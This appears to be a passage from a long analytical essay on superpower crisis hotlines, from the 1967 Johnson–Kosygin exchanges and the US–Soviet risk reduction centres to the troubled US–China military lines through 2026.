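The United States conveyed its warning by moving the Sixth Fleet. While Johnson was out of the room, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson agreed when he came back, and McNamara gave the order by telephone. In his 1986 book *Blundering into Disaster*, which Miller quotes, McNamara wrote that Johnson moved the fleet close to the Syrian coast to show determination, and that Kosygin was in effect telling Johnson that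 if he wanted war he would get it.

The records from 1967 are less dramatic. In a written order dated 11:22 a.m., the Joint Chiefs described the movement as precautionary. They told the carriers to steam at moderate speed and not to go east of longitude 33° without permission, which kept them almost 200 kilometres from the nearest part of the Israeli and Lebanese coast and farther from Syria's. Kosygin had threatened action against Israel and warned that it might lead to a clash with the United States, but he had not threatened to attack the United States.

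Kosygin's next message left Moscow at 9:44, five minutes after the Americans sent Johnson's. He wrote that Johnson's information was wrong, that Moscow was in constant contact with Damascus, and that Israel was advancing on the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. He suggested that Johnson check with the American embassy in Syria, if he had anyone there. Johnson had no one there, so Helms was trying to get news through friendly governments whose missions in Damascus were still open. Most people in the Situation Room suspected that Kosygin was right about the advance.

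Johnson had used the hotline to pass on a report that the fighting was over before his own government could confirm it. At about 10 a.m. Katzenbach asked the Israeli ambassador whether the report had been correct, and warned that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if it was not. The ambassador denied any move on Damascus. Johnson relayed that assurance to Moscow at 10:58. He added that Israel had agreed to whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's General Odd Bull proposed, which his advisers had learned from the televised Security Council session.

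At 11:31 Kosygin wrote that he had just been in touch with Damascus again. He now reported fighting around Kuneitra, a town on the Golan, and no longer mentioned an offensive towards the capital. Each leader had relied on an ally's version of the battle, and both accounts were becoming more modest. At 11:58 Johnson replied that military action seemed to be coming to an end. The exchange of six messages took three hours and ten minutes.

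Kosygin's threat led the Americans to move the fleet and sharpen their demands on Israel that morning. Its effect on Israel is harder to establish. Before Kosygin wrote, the Israelis had told the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, that they believed the firing had stopped, and Miller notes that Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights by 10 June. Barbour reported that evening that the Israelis had decided to implement the ceasefire before he received Washington's account of Katzenbach's protest. The reasons he gave included their exposed position in Syria, the mood of the Security Council and clear signs of American anxiety. He also thought they had deliberately delayed until they were alarmingly close to the brink.

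Moscow made much the same threat through other channels. That day it broke off relations with Israel, and at the UN a Soviet diplomat named Shevchenko warned his American counterpart that military measures might follow. In a second conversation he said that if Israel took Damascus, the Soviet Union would have to respond. Kosygin had not specified this limit. The American diplomats also judged Shevchenko to be worried rather than threatening, which would have helped the people debating the tone of Kosygin's translated message. But their report went by ordinary telegram, reaching the State Department at 3:41 p.m. and the White House at 6:17, hours after the crisis had passed. Kosygin's more alarming message had arrived over the hotline in 17 minutes.

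Miller cites the 10 June message as a case in which the hotline intensified a crisis, which is a fair description of the first hour. It is less clear that the two governments would have been safer without the hotline. The Soviets could have made the threat in New York or through an embassy, and Johnson would then have had no equally quick way to tell Kosygin that he was also pressing Israel. The hotline helped mostly because the two sides could exchange several replies in one morning, while the situation on the ground was changing.

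### The India–Pakistan war of 1971

In 1971 the Nixon administration used the hotline to press Moscow to restrain India. India had invaded East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, on 22 November, and Pakistan attacked India on 3 December. The Soviet Union was India's main backer, and President Richard Nixon favoured Pakistan. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, feared that after winning in the east, India would seize territory in West Pakistan.

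Washington and Moscow already had a channel through the Soviet embassy. The ambassador, Dobrynin, was on leave, so Kissinger dealt with his deputy, Yuli Vorontsov, and gave him an oral message for the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, according to the Department of State. Nixon also wrote to Brezhnev on 10 December. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes a message of that date as a hotline message, but the evidence favours 12 December as the date the line was used. A handwritten note on the American text of the 12th identifies it as a hotline message, and Kissinger's memoirs give the same date.

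On the morning of Sunday 12 December, Nixon, Kissinger and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, met in the Oval Office without anyone from the State or Defense departments. In a memoir extract printed in Time, Kissinger called their decision the first to risk war in the three-way relationship between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They sent the message at 11:30 a.m., the first time the administration had used the link. Soon afterwards Nixon and Kissinger left for a meeting in the Azores.

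Nixon (1971), in *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, complained that India's assurances were still not concrete. He stood by his letter of 10 December and warned that time was short if the United States and the Soviet Union were to avoid "consequences neither of us want". He used the hotline to press for a quicker answer through the established confidential channels, where he proposed that the two governments continue their consultations.

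The Soviet reply arrived at 5 a.m. the next day, more than 17 hours later. It was a holding reply in which the Soviet leaders wrote that they had studied the message, were clarifying the circumstances in India, and would report back without delay (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, 1971). Haig had to forward it by telegram to Kissinger in the Azores because the American terminals were in Washington and the people who had sent the message were away.

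Vorontsov delivered the fuller answer by hand to the White House at 3 a.m. on 14 December. According to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1971) of a meeting later that day, an American official told him that Nixon and Kissinger found it vague on the point that mattered most to them, whether India planned to take territory in West Pakistan. The official then gave Vorontsov the American understanding of what the Soviet assurance meant, a kind of clarification that was easier in person than by teleprinter.

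Kissinger thought that these messages, together with other American pressure, had helped stop the war from spreading to the west. Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and India then stopped fighting in the west. That outcome is equally consistent with his account and with India never having intended to go further. The hotline message corrected no error, and Vorontsov could have passed on most of its contents within hours. Nixon used the line mainly to show how seriously he took the matter.

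The hotline message was probably intended for Beijing as well as Moscow. On 17 December the American government sent China a list of the steps it had taken since Haig met the Chinese ambassador, Huang Hua, in New York on the day of the hotline message. The State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971) puts the use of the hotline first. Nixon and Kissinger were then building a relationship with Beijing, which supported Pakistan, and wanted it to see that they had put pressure on the Soviets.

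### The October war of 1973

The next Middle East war began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On 22 October the Security Council adopted a ceasefire resolution that Washington and Moscow had worked out together, but Israeli forces kept moving and cut off an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. On 23 October Brezhnev complained to Nixon about the Israeli violations, and Nixon answered the same day. As in 1967, the Soviet leader demanded that the president control Israel, and the president replied that he was trying. Accounts of the crisis usually place this exchange on the hotline, but the gravest message of the war was sent another way.

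On the evening of 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger, by then secretary of state, and read him a letter from Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. Kissinger and a small group of officials met late into the night without Nixon. Shortly before midnight they put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Early on 25 October they sent Dobrynin a reply in Nixon's name that rejected joint intervention and warned the Soviet Union against intervening alone. Later that day the Soviet Union accepted a UN force without troops from either superpower.

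Both the threat and the answer therefore went through the ambassador, although the hotline was available. Dobrynin's call took only minutes, so speed does not explain the choice. He had been Kissinger's regular contact for more than four years, and either man could ask the other what a sentence meant. Kosygin's very similar threat in 1967 had come over the hotline, and Johnson's advisers had spent part of the morning trying to work out its tone.

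No published hotline message explained the alert to Moscow. Technically, this was the kind of case the link was built for, a sudden change in nuclear readiness that the other side was bound to detect. But the American officials wanted the Soviets to notice it and worry. During the *Liberty* incident, Johnson had used the line to make a military movement look less threatening. A similar explanation in October 1973 would have defeated the alert's purpose, so the Soviet leaders had to work out what the alert meant from their own intelligence, the news and Nixon's letter.

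### Cyprus, Afghanistan and the 1980s

The evidence for later uses is much weaker. Many lists of hotline crises include Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in July 1974, but they generally give neither the text of a message nor its sender and recipient. A message is plausible because Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war, which gave the superpowers reason to talk. But the use remains unconfirmed, so its effect can't be assessed.

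Afghanistan is a better case. After Soviet troops invaded in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter said he had used the hotline to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller reports this from a 2020 workshop paper by Leonid Ryabikhin, so it is a participant's claim at second hand. If Carter described it correctly, he was condemning a decision that Moscow had already carried out, not correcting a Soviet misunderstanding. Soviet troops stayed until 1989. An ambassador could have delivered the same protest, though perhaps with less force.

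Popular histories report that in the 1980s the Soviets used the link to ask about events in Lebanon and the Reagan administration used it to comment on the unrest in Poland. These reports are the weakest of all, since they usually lack dates or quotations. They may still be true, because the 1985 directive included a secrecy rule, which makes the lack of published messages from those years poor evidence that none were sent. The 2016 American warning about election interference, which the press often attributed to the "red phone", went over a different line.

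## What other lines did Washington and Moscow add?

The leaders' hotline was unsuited to routine business because an American president had to approve every message, and any message was alarming in itself. Miller adds that using the line can bypass diplomats who are already working on a problem, or disrupt the normal flow of intelligence. These drawbacks matter little if messages are rare, but by the late 2010s the two governments were exchanging more than 2,000 notices a year under New START, a treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. That was more than any president could have dealt with. The hotline was also unsuited to local accidents. If two aircraft are about to collide, only the officers controlling the flights can prevent it, and they have minutes at most.

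### The duty to notify

The 1963 memorandum did not require either leader to send a message. On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed to add satellites to the hotline, the two governments also signed what became known as the Accident Measures Agreement. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other immediately of two kinds of event if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The first is an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The second is the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications. After an incident with a weapon, its owner must also immediately try to make it harmless or destroy it.

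Each side must also announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, the governments may choose to send or request information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, and the rest can go through any channel, including the embassies.

The agreement's weak point is that each government decides for itself whether an event has created a risk of war. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The incident closely resembled what the agreement describes, but there is no public record that Moscow notified Washington. Soviet officials could have argued that Petrov's decision had removed the risk. They also had reason not to tell their main adversary that the system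 was faulty.

Missile tests are easier to report because the government plans them and admits no failure by announcing them. In 1988 the two sides extended the duty to give notice to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was heading. The agreement, which Russian Life (2009) reprints, requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area.

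### Offices that never close

By then the governments had created offices to handle such notices. The idea came from a working group led by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, which in 1983 proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, keep the two sides in contact during nuclear terrorism, and discuss nuclear doctrine. On 15 September 1987 the two governments signed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, but gave them the narrower task of exchanging the notifications that other agreements required.

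According to CIA reports cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the American delegation suggested several roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. Some American commentators instead blamed the Reagan administration for the narrow scope, suspecting that it wanted to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations.

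The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. In Washington, technical staff work around the clock, translating each incoming message immediately and passing it to the agencies concerned. Negotiators settle in advance what each type of notification must contain, so the staff can send one without waiting for a senior official's decision. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notifications "in essence preauthorized".

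In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. It later took on agreements about conventional and chemical weapons, and by 2023 it served 13 treaties and agreements and was in contact with more than 50 countries and organisations besides Russia. Its director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the figures for 2022:

| Agreement | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
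| New START | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,561 | 36 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 | 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches) | 66 | 114 |
| Two US–Russian treaties on nuclear tests | 8 | 8 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 2 |

That is about 5,000 notifications, compared with roughly 6,300 in 2017. Most of the fall came from the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, which accounted for about 1,000 notifications in 2017 and none after 2020. Only New START and the test treaties involved only the United States and Russia. New START alone produced almost six messages a day in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

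The operators also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. These tests show that the equipment works, and the daily notices give staff practice in reading a message, translating it and getting it to the right agency. An unusual message therefore reaches people who are already on duty and know where to send it. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, is sympathetic to the centres, but she and Zhukov concede that the number of notifications does not directly measure risk, and that there is little public evidence that the centres have made war less likely.

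The best example of their use came after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in October 1973. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre that reported the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Unlike in 1973, American officials wanted to reassure Moscow, and the centre gave them a quick way to do so. The message fitted none of the standard forms, but the centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires.

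Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in January 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were going to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early warning system. When the system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached those officers if it had gone through the Russian centre. That is likely, since the centre is part of the Defence Ministry, but it is not certain, because it is still not known why the notice got lost.

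### What remained after New START

The legal basis for New START notifications ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but most of the notifications had stopped more than two and a half years earlier. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States kept sending notifications voluntarily until that June, hoping to persuade Russia to return.

Neither government has restored it. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Staying within the limits does not require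 either side to report where its missiles are.

The main US–Russian messages still being sent are probably notices of missile launches. The 1988 agreement that requires them is separate from New START, and after the suspension both governments said they would continue to use the centres for it. The channel still worked in November 2024, when Russia used it to warn of its missile launch against Ukraine. The two older treaties on nuclear tests also require a few messages. From 2017 to 2022 each government sent exactly eight notifications a year under them, however bad relations were. The centres also test the link and exchange maintenance messages, which Daniel confirmed in 2023 was continuing.

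The wider European traffic has probably shrunk too, because Russia left the conventional forces treaty in November 2023 and the United States and its allies then suspended it. No public figures cover the months since New START expired, so it is uncertain how busy the line is now. It has almost certainly lost most of the US–Russian traffic that kept its staff in practice, though the tests every two hours would still reveal a technical fault.

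### Cyber incidents and the message of October 2016

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. Their joint statement, published by the Obama administration (2013), created two other links. National computer emergency response teams, the technicians who deal with attacks on networks, would exchange information about malicious software. Senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line for a crisis, which the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes as a secure voice line between the American cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

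The centres were to carry "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern", as quoted in Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013). A government that found an attack coming from the other country's territory could ask about it before deciding how to respond.

The United States first used the arrangement on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. Russian military intelligence had been releasing e-mails stolen from the Democratic Party, and hackers had scanned the election systems of several states. Obama had warned Putin in person on 5 September, and on 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written warning to pass on.

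The full text of the October message is not public. NBC Philadelphia quotes one sentence, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," and another in which the United States promised to hold Russia to those standards. The fullest official account, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, describes a message that referred to the scanning of state systems and to a public statement American agencies had made on 7 October, but the passage it quotes is blacked out.

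Sources differ on how directly the Americans accused Russia. McClure (2016) writes in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling* that the message avoided a specific claim about who was responsible. A later press report, reproduced by Election Law Blog, says the White House offered Moscow detailed documents on Russia's role and warned of a broader conflict. The public statement of 7 October may explain part of the difference. In it, the agencies blamed the Russian government for stealing the e-mails but said they could not yet attribute the scanning to it. A message mainly about the scanning would have needed the same caution. The documents may have been the technical information that the committee says the Americans sent afterwards.

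The committee knows of eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and had been a victim of some of it too.

American officials also gave different accounts of why they used this line. Rice told the committee that it was not meant to escalate the dispute. It answered Russian officials' frequent complaint that Washington was not using the standard official channels. But an unnamed senior official quoted by McClure said that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Another official thought the message itself was muddled, according to emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016). That view is understandable because the 2013 arrangement was designed for questions about incidents, and the Americans used it both to ask about one and to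 threaten a response.

Rice and her deputy, Avril Haines, believed the warnings as a whole had worked. Rice told the committee she had seen no sign of further hacking before the election, and that the e-mails still appearing had been stolen earlier. Haines thought Obama's warning to Putin had helped deter Russia from tampering with the vote itself. But later evidence showed that Russian military intelligence was still probing county election websites in October, and that days before the election it sent more than 100 e-mails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

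The effect of the 31 October message is even harder to isolate, because it was the last of at least five direct warnings and Rice thought Obama had already delivered the American position when he spoke to Putin in September. The exchange shows that the centres could carry a cyber complaint and return an answer. But the arrangement provided no way to settle the facts if Moscow denied a cyber operation, whereas each side's sensors can detect the other's missile launches.

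Governments have since made little use of the centres for cyber incidents. The American centre recorded only 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including those under a separate arrangement among European and North American states. Those states first used that arrangement to share information about the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers compromised widely used network software.

### Syria and Ukraine

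Russia began air strikes in Syria on 30 September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already bombing Islamic State there. In October the two militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety and set up a deconfliction line between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian command in Syria. Officers made ten or twelve calls on busy days because they had practical things to discuss every day, such as which aircraft would be where.

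The line was still vulnerable to political disputes. In April 2017 American officers used it to warn the Russians at a Syrian air base before American cruise missiles struck the base. Russia then announced that it was suspending the memorandum. But Russian and coalition aircraft were still flying in the same airspace, and the arrangement was working again in May.

The line for Ukraine opened on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion. It connected the US European Command in Germany with the Russian Defence Ministry. In November 2022, Reuters cited an American official as saying that the two militaries had used it only once, when the Americans called to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. They did not use it when a missile landed in Poland, a NATO member, that month.

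The two wars explain the difference more than the equipment does. American pilots were not flying combat missions over Ukraine, so there were few flights to keep apart. The United States was also arming Ukraine, and regularly discussing operations there with the Russians could have helped them fight Ukrainian forces. The line was in effect a precaution against the war spreading to NATO territory, so a low number of calls does not mean it failed. But its operators had much less practice at solving problems together than those in Syria.

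Little recent public information is available on either line. In August 2023 the historian Bernd Greiner told DW that established communication between the two countries' armed forces, and between their diplomats, had virtually broken off. But he also said that outsiders cannot see military contacts, so his remarks are weak evidence that the Ukraine line had closed. It is unclear whether that line is still staffed. The Syrian line lost much of its original purpose in December 2024, when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, whose forces Russian aircraft had been supporting. Its present status is also uncertain.

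## Why have US–China hotlines gone unanswered?

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has a good reputation in Washington. *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) quotes Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, as saying that such lines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

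That describes only some of the failures. In April 2001 Chinese officials did not pick up the telephone. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled whole series of military talks, and in February 2023 it refused a request for a call. Better staffing might fix the first problem, but it would not help when a government has decided not to talk.

### The lines and the people at each end

The United States and China began negotiating the presidential line after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, according to War on the Rocks. President Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, announced the line in 1997, and Clinton said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice".

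The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) took years to negotiate. Beijing became more willing to discuss a military line after a Chinese submarine surfaced within five miles of an American aircraft carrier near Okinawa in October 2006 and China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in January 2007. However, Hudson Institute's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* predicted that the line would do little about the different ways the two defence establishments respond to emergencies. President George W. Bush raised the matter with the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, in September 2007 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*), and a Pentagon official and a Chinese general signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. In April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call, briefly congratulating the Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie, on his recent promotion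 (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

China's defence minister has less authority over the military than the American defence secretary, who comes directly below the president in the chain of command. The Chinese minister mainly handles relations with foreign militaries, while the Central Military Commission, which the Party leader chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A call from the defence secretary to the minister therefore does not reach the person who controls the Chinese forces.

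| Line | Date | American end | Chinese end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential line | 1998 | President | President |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Defense secretary or another senior official or officer | Defence minister or another senior official or officer |
| Cyber-crime line | 2015 | Justice and Homeland Security departments | Ministry of Public Security |
| Theatre-commander calls | 2024 | Head of Indo-Pacific Command | Head of a PLA theatre command |

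Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on the cyber-crime line in September 2015. It was meant for disputes over requests for help with investigations, such as one side complaining that the other was not acting on a request. Miller dates the line to 2016 and cites a later round of the two governments' talks on cyber-crime. Little public information exists on whether officials have used it.

In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. American officials had wanted contact at this level because theatre commanders direct the ships and aircraft that might collide. But these theatre-commander calls are not a standing line, and The Watch, a US military magazine, concluded that the talks of this period had not produced a reliable crisis link.

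### How the two militaries arrange a call

In September 2015 the two defence ministries added an annex on crises to their earlier agreements. Under the US Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), the side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. The proposal names the caller and the person to be reached, gives the reason for the call and a preferred and an alternative time, and specifies a voice, video or non-secure line. In normal times the requesting side should give 48 hours' notice.

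When one side proposes a call, the other should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". In a crisis, either side can request a call without advance notice. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone of lower rank. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the first proposal.

If two aircraft collided at noon on Monday and the Pentagon sent its proposal an hour later, Beijing could take until one o'clock on Tuesday to answer, and the two officials could wait until one o'clock on Wednesday to talk, without either side missing a deadline. In June 1967, by contrast, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in a little over three hours.

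The DTL needs this procedure partly because it is a telephone. A teleprinter in Moscow could print the president's message without anyone there agreeing to receive it, but a conversation needs two people at the same time, so one side has to ask and the other has to agree. The two ministries also chose to make calls voluntary, when they could have agreed to keep an officer on duty at each end with instructions to pick up. Either side may refuse a call in writing without giving reasons, although officials should discuss every proposed call at an annual meeting.

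Call routing within Beijing may be another obstacle. The Defence Telephone Link (DTL) reportedly runs through a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership compound, and that office decides whether to forward a call to the Defence Ministry or to PLA headquarters.

Officials regularly use the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) for routine business. But RAND analyst Morris and US Army colonel Marcrum found no sign that it was used in December 2016, when the PLA seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea.

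### The collision near Hainan, April 2001

The usual example of unanswered calls predates the DTL. At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, about 100 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

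The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, went to his embassy and tried to call the Foreign Ministry, but "they weren't answering the phone", he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026). At about nine that evening the ministry called him and asked him to come at once, so the silence between them lasted about 12 hours. Morris and Marcrum put it at 24 hours, but Tang, China's foreign minister at the time, also dates the first meeting to the day of the collision in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009).

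It is much harder to establish what happened on the presidential line. The Wire China (2021), citing Bush's memoir, describes around 12 attempts to call Jiang over "several agonizing days". Morris and Marcrum write that the two sides did not use the hotline at all. A Newsweek report from that week, summarised in Digital Journal's *White House Called Friends Of Bush Sr. For Advice*, suggests the White House thought a hotline call would be premature. These accounts could all be true if Bush's staff tried to arrange a call through ordinary channels, but no document shows whether they did.

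Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, recalled getting Argentine officials to carry a telephone to her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue and telling him, "Tell your leaders to take our call." Geographical, which quotes her, presents this call as the end of a silence of more than 12 hours. But Jiang left Beijing for Latin America only on 4 April. If Rice's counterpart was travelling with him, she reached him several days after the collision, long after the Foreign Ministry had begun talking to Prueher.

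The silence on the first day had practical causes. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), American diplomats recall that nobody was at the Foreign Ministry that morning, that it had no round-the-clock operations centre, and that China's leaders were out planting trees. Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, later learned at a seminar on the crisis in Beijing that Hainan had sent the capital five different accounts of the collision, including reports from the navy, the army, the provincial governor and the senior Party official. Chinese participants confirmed to him that Beijing had not known what to do.

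The Chinese diplomats also needed instructions. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted "a pretty good game plan" before they spoke to anybody. Tang's memoir supports this. He writes that "the Center", the Party's top leadership, set both the general line and the tactics. On 4 April Jiang put Hu Jintao, then vice-president, in charge and told the Foreign Ministry to "earnestly implement the directives of the Center".

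Ted Gong, an American consular officer on Hainan, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026) that he had "almost direct lines to the President". Watching his Chinese counterparts across the table, he noticed how different their system was.

A quicker answer might have spared US officials an anxious day, although the embassy confirmed that Sunday that the crew were safe. It probably would not have freed the crew sooner, because once the two sides were talking, they disagreed about who had caused the collision and whether the United States should apologise. Prueher and his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Wenzhong, held eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April, and the Americans submitted six drafts of a letter. The final version used "very sorry" twice, once for the loss of the pilot and once for the landing without permission. China let the crew leave on 12 April.

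An earlier communication failure might have mattered more. Chinese pilots from Hainan had been flying dangerously close to American aircraft for some time. A few weeks before the collision, Blair told the defence attaché in Beijing to warn the PLA that somebody was going to get hurt. The attaché delivered the message, but Blair never found out whether it went any further than that first meeting.

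According to Geographical, a call from Clinton also went unanswered in 1999, a year after the presidential line opened. He was ringing to apologise after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war.

### Cancelled talks in 2022 and a refused call in 2023

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. China suspended military communication with the US in protest, as Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* reports. On 5 August, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where naval and air officers review unsafe encounters.

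The announcement did not mention the DTL, so formally Beijing had cancelled meetings but left the telephone line in place. But American newspapers reported that week that senior Chinese officers were not returning Pentagon calls, which made the distinction less meaningful in practice. The suspension did not end all contact, as the defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its Defence Ministry said a few days later that the United States had failed to create a suitable atmosphere for talks when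 it shot down the balloon.

That time, Beijing received the request, considered it and declined, and it later gave a public reason. Declining is one of the two replies that the 2015 annex provides for. Washington may well have found the refusal more frustrating than silence, but it at least knew that its message had arrived.

A few months later China declined a meeting between Austin and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, at a conference in Singapore. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing demanded that the sanctions be lifted.

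### Calls that did go through

The best-known counter-example is a pair of calls between General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart. Milley told a Senate committee in September 2021 that intelligence had convinced him the Chinese were worried about an American attack. He called Li on 30 October 2020, four days before the US presidential election, to reassure him that none was coming. The Chinese asked for a second call on 31 December, and the generals spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

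Milley's first call came the day after US and Chinese defence officials finished a two-day video conference on crisis communications, the first meeting of a working group on the subject. In a statement reprinted by Defense-Aerospace (2020), the Pentagon said the two sides had agreed on the need for "timely communication during a crisis". *China, US militaries to enhance dialogue, manage differences* (Zhang, 2020) reports that a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman described the talks in similar terms.

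These calls show that a senior Chinese officer could talk to an American one at a tense moment, and that Beijing would ask for a call when it was worried, but not that the two could have talked within an hour of an emergency. No aircraft had crashed, and the second call took place eight days after the Chinese requested it, which gave leaders on both sides plenty of time to approve what their generals would say.

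### Military contacts from late 2023 to December 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. At the end of that month, the Chinese Defence Ministry said the two sides were "communicating and coordinating" on the details (Jiang, 2023, *China, US military talks reopening*). The top officers of the two militaries held a video call in December. Chinese spokesman Wu Qian called its results "positive and constructive" and said future contact should rest on "equality and respect" (Arms Control Association, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). The two sides held defence policy talks in Beijing in September 2024, the same month Paparo made his first call to a theatre commander.

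The contacts continued after the change of administration in Washington. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke by video with the Chinese minister, Dong Jun, on 9 September 2025, and the two met in Malaysia at the end of October. Hegseth then announced that they had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise" (TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*). The Chinese account put more emphasis on Taiwan. Dong urged the United States to "act and speak prudently" about the island (TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness*).

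The two sides met more often in 2026. Donald Trump visited Beijing with Hegseth in May, and the two countries held maritime safety talks in Hawaii at the end of the month. At the end of August, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada, ending a two-year break in contact between theatre commanders. Yang heads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the area around Taiwan.

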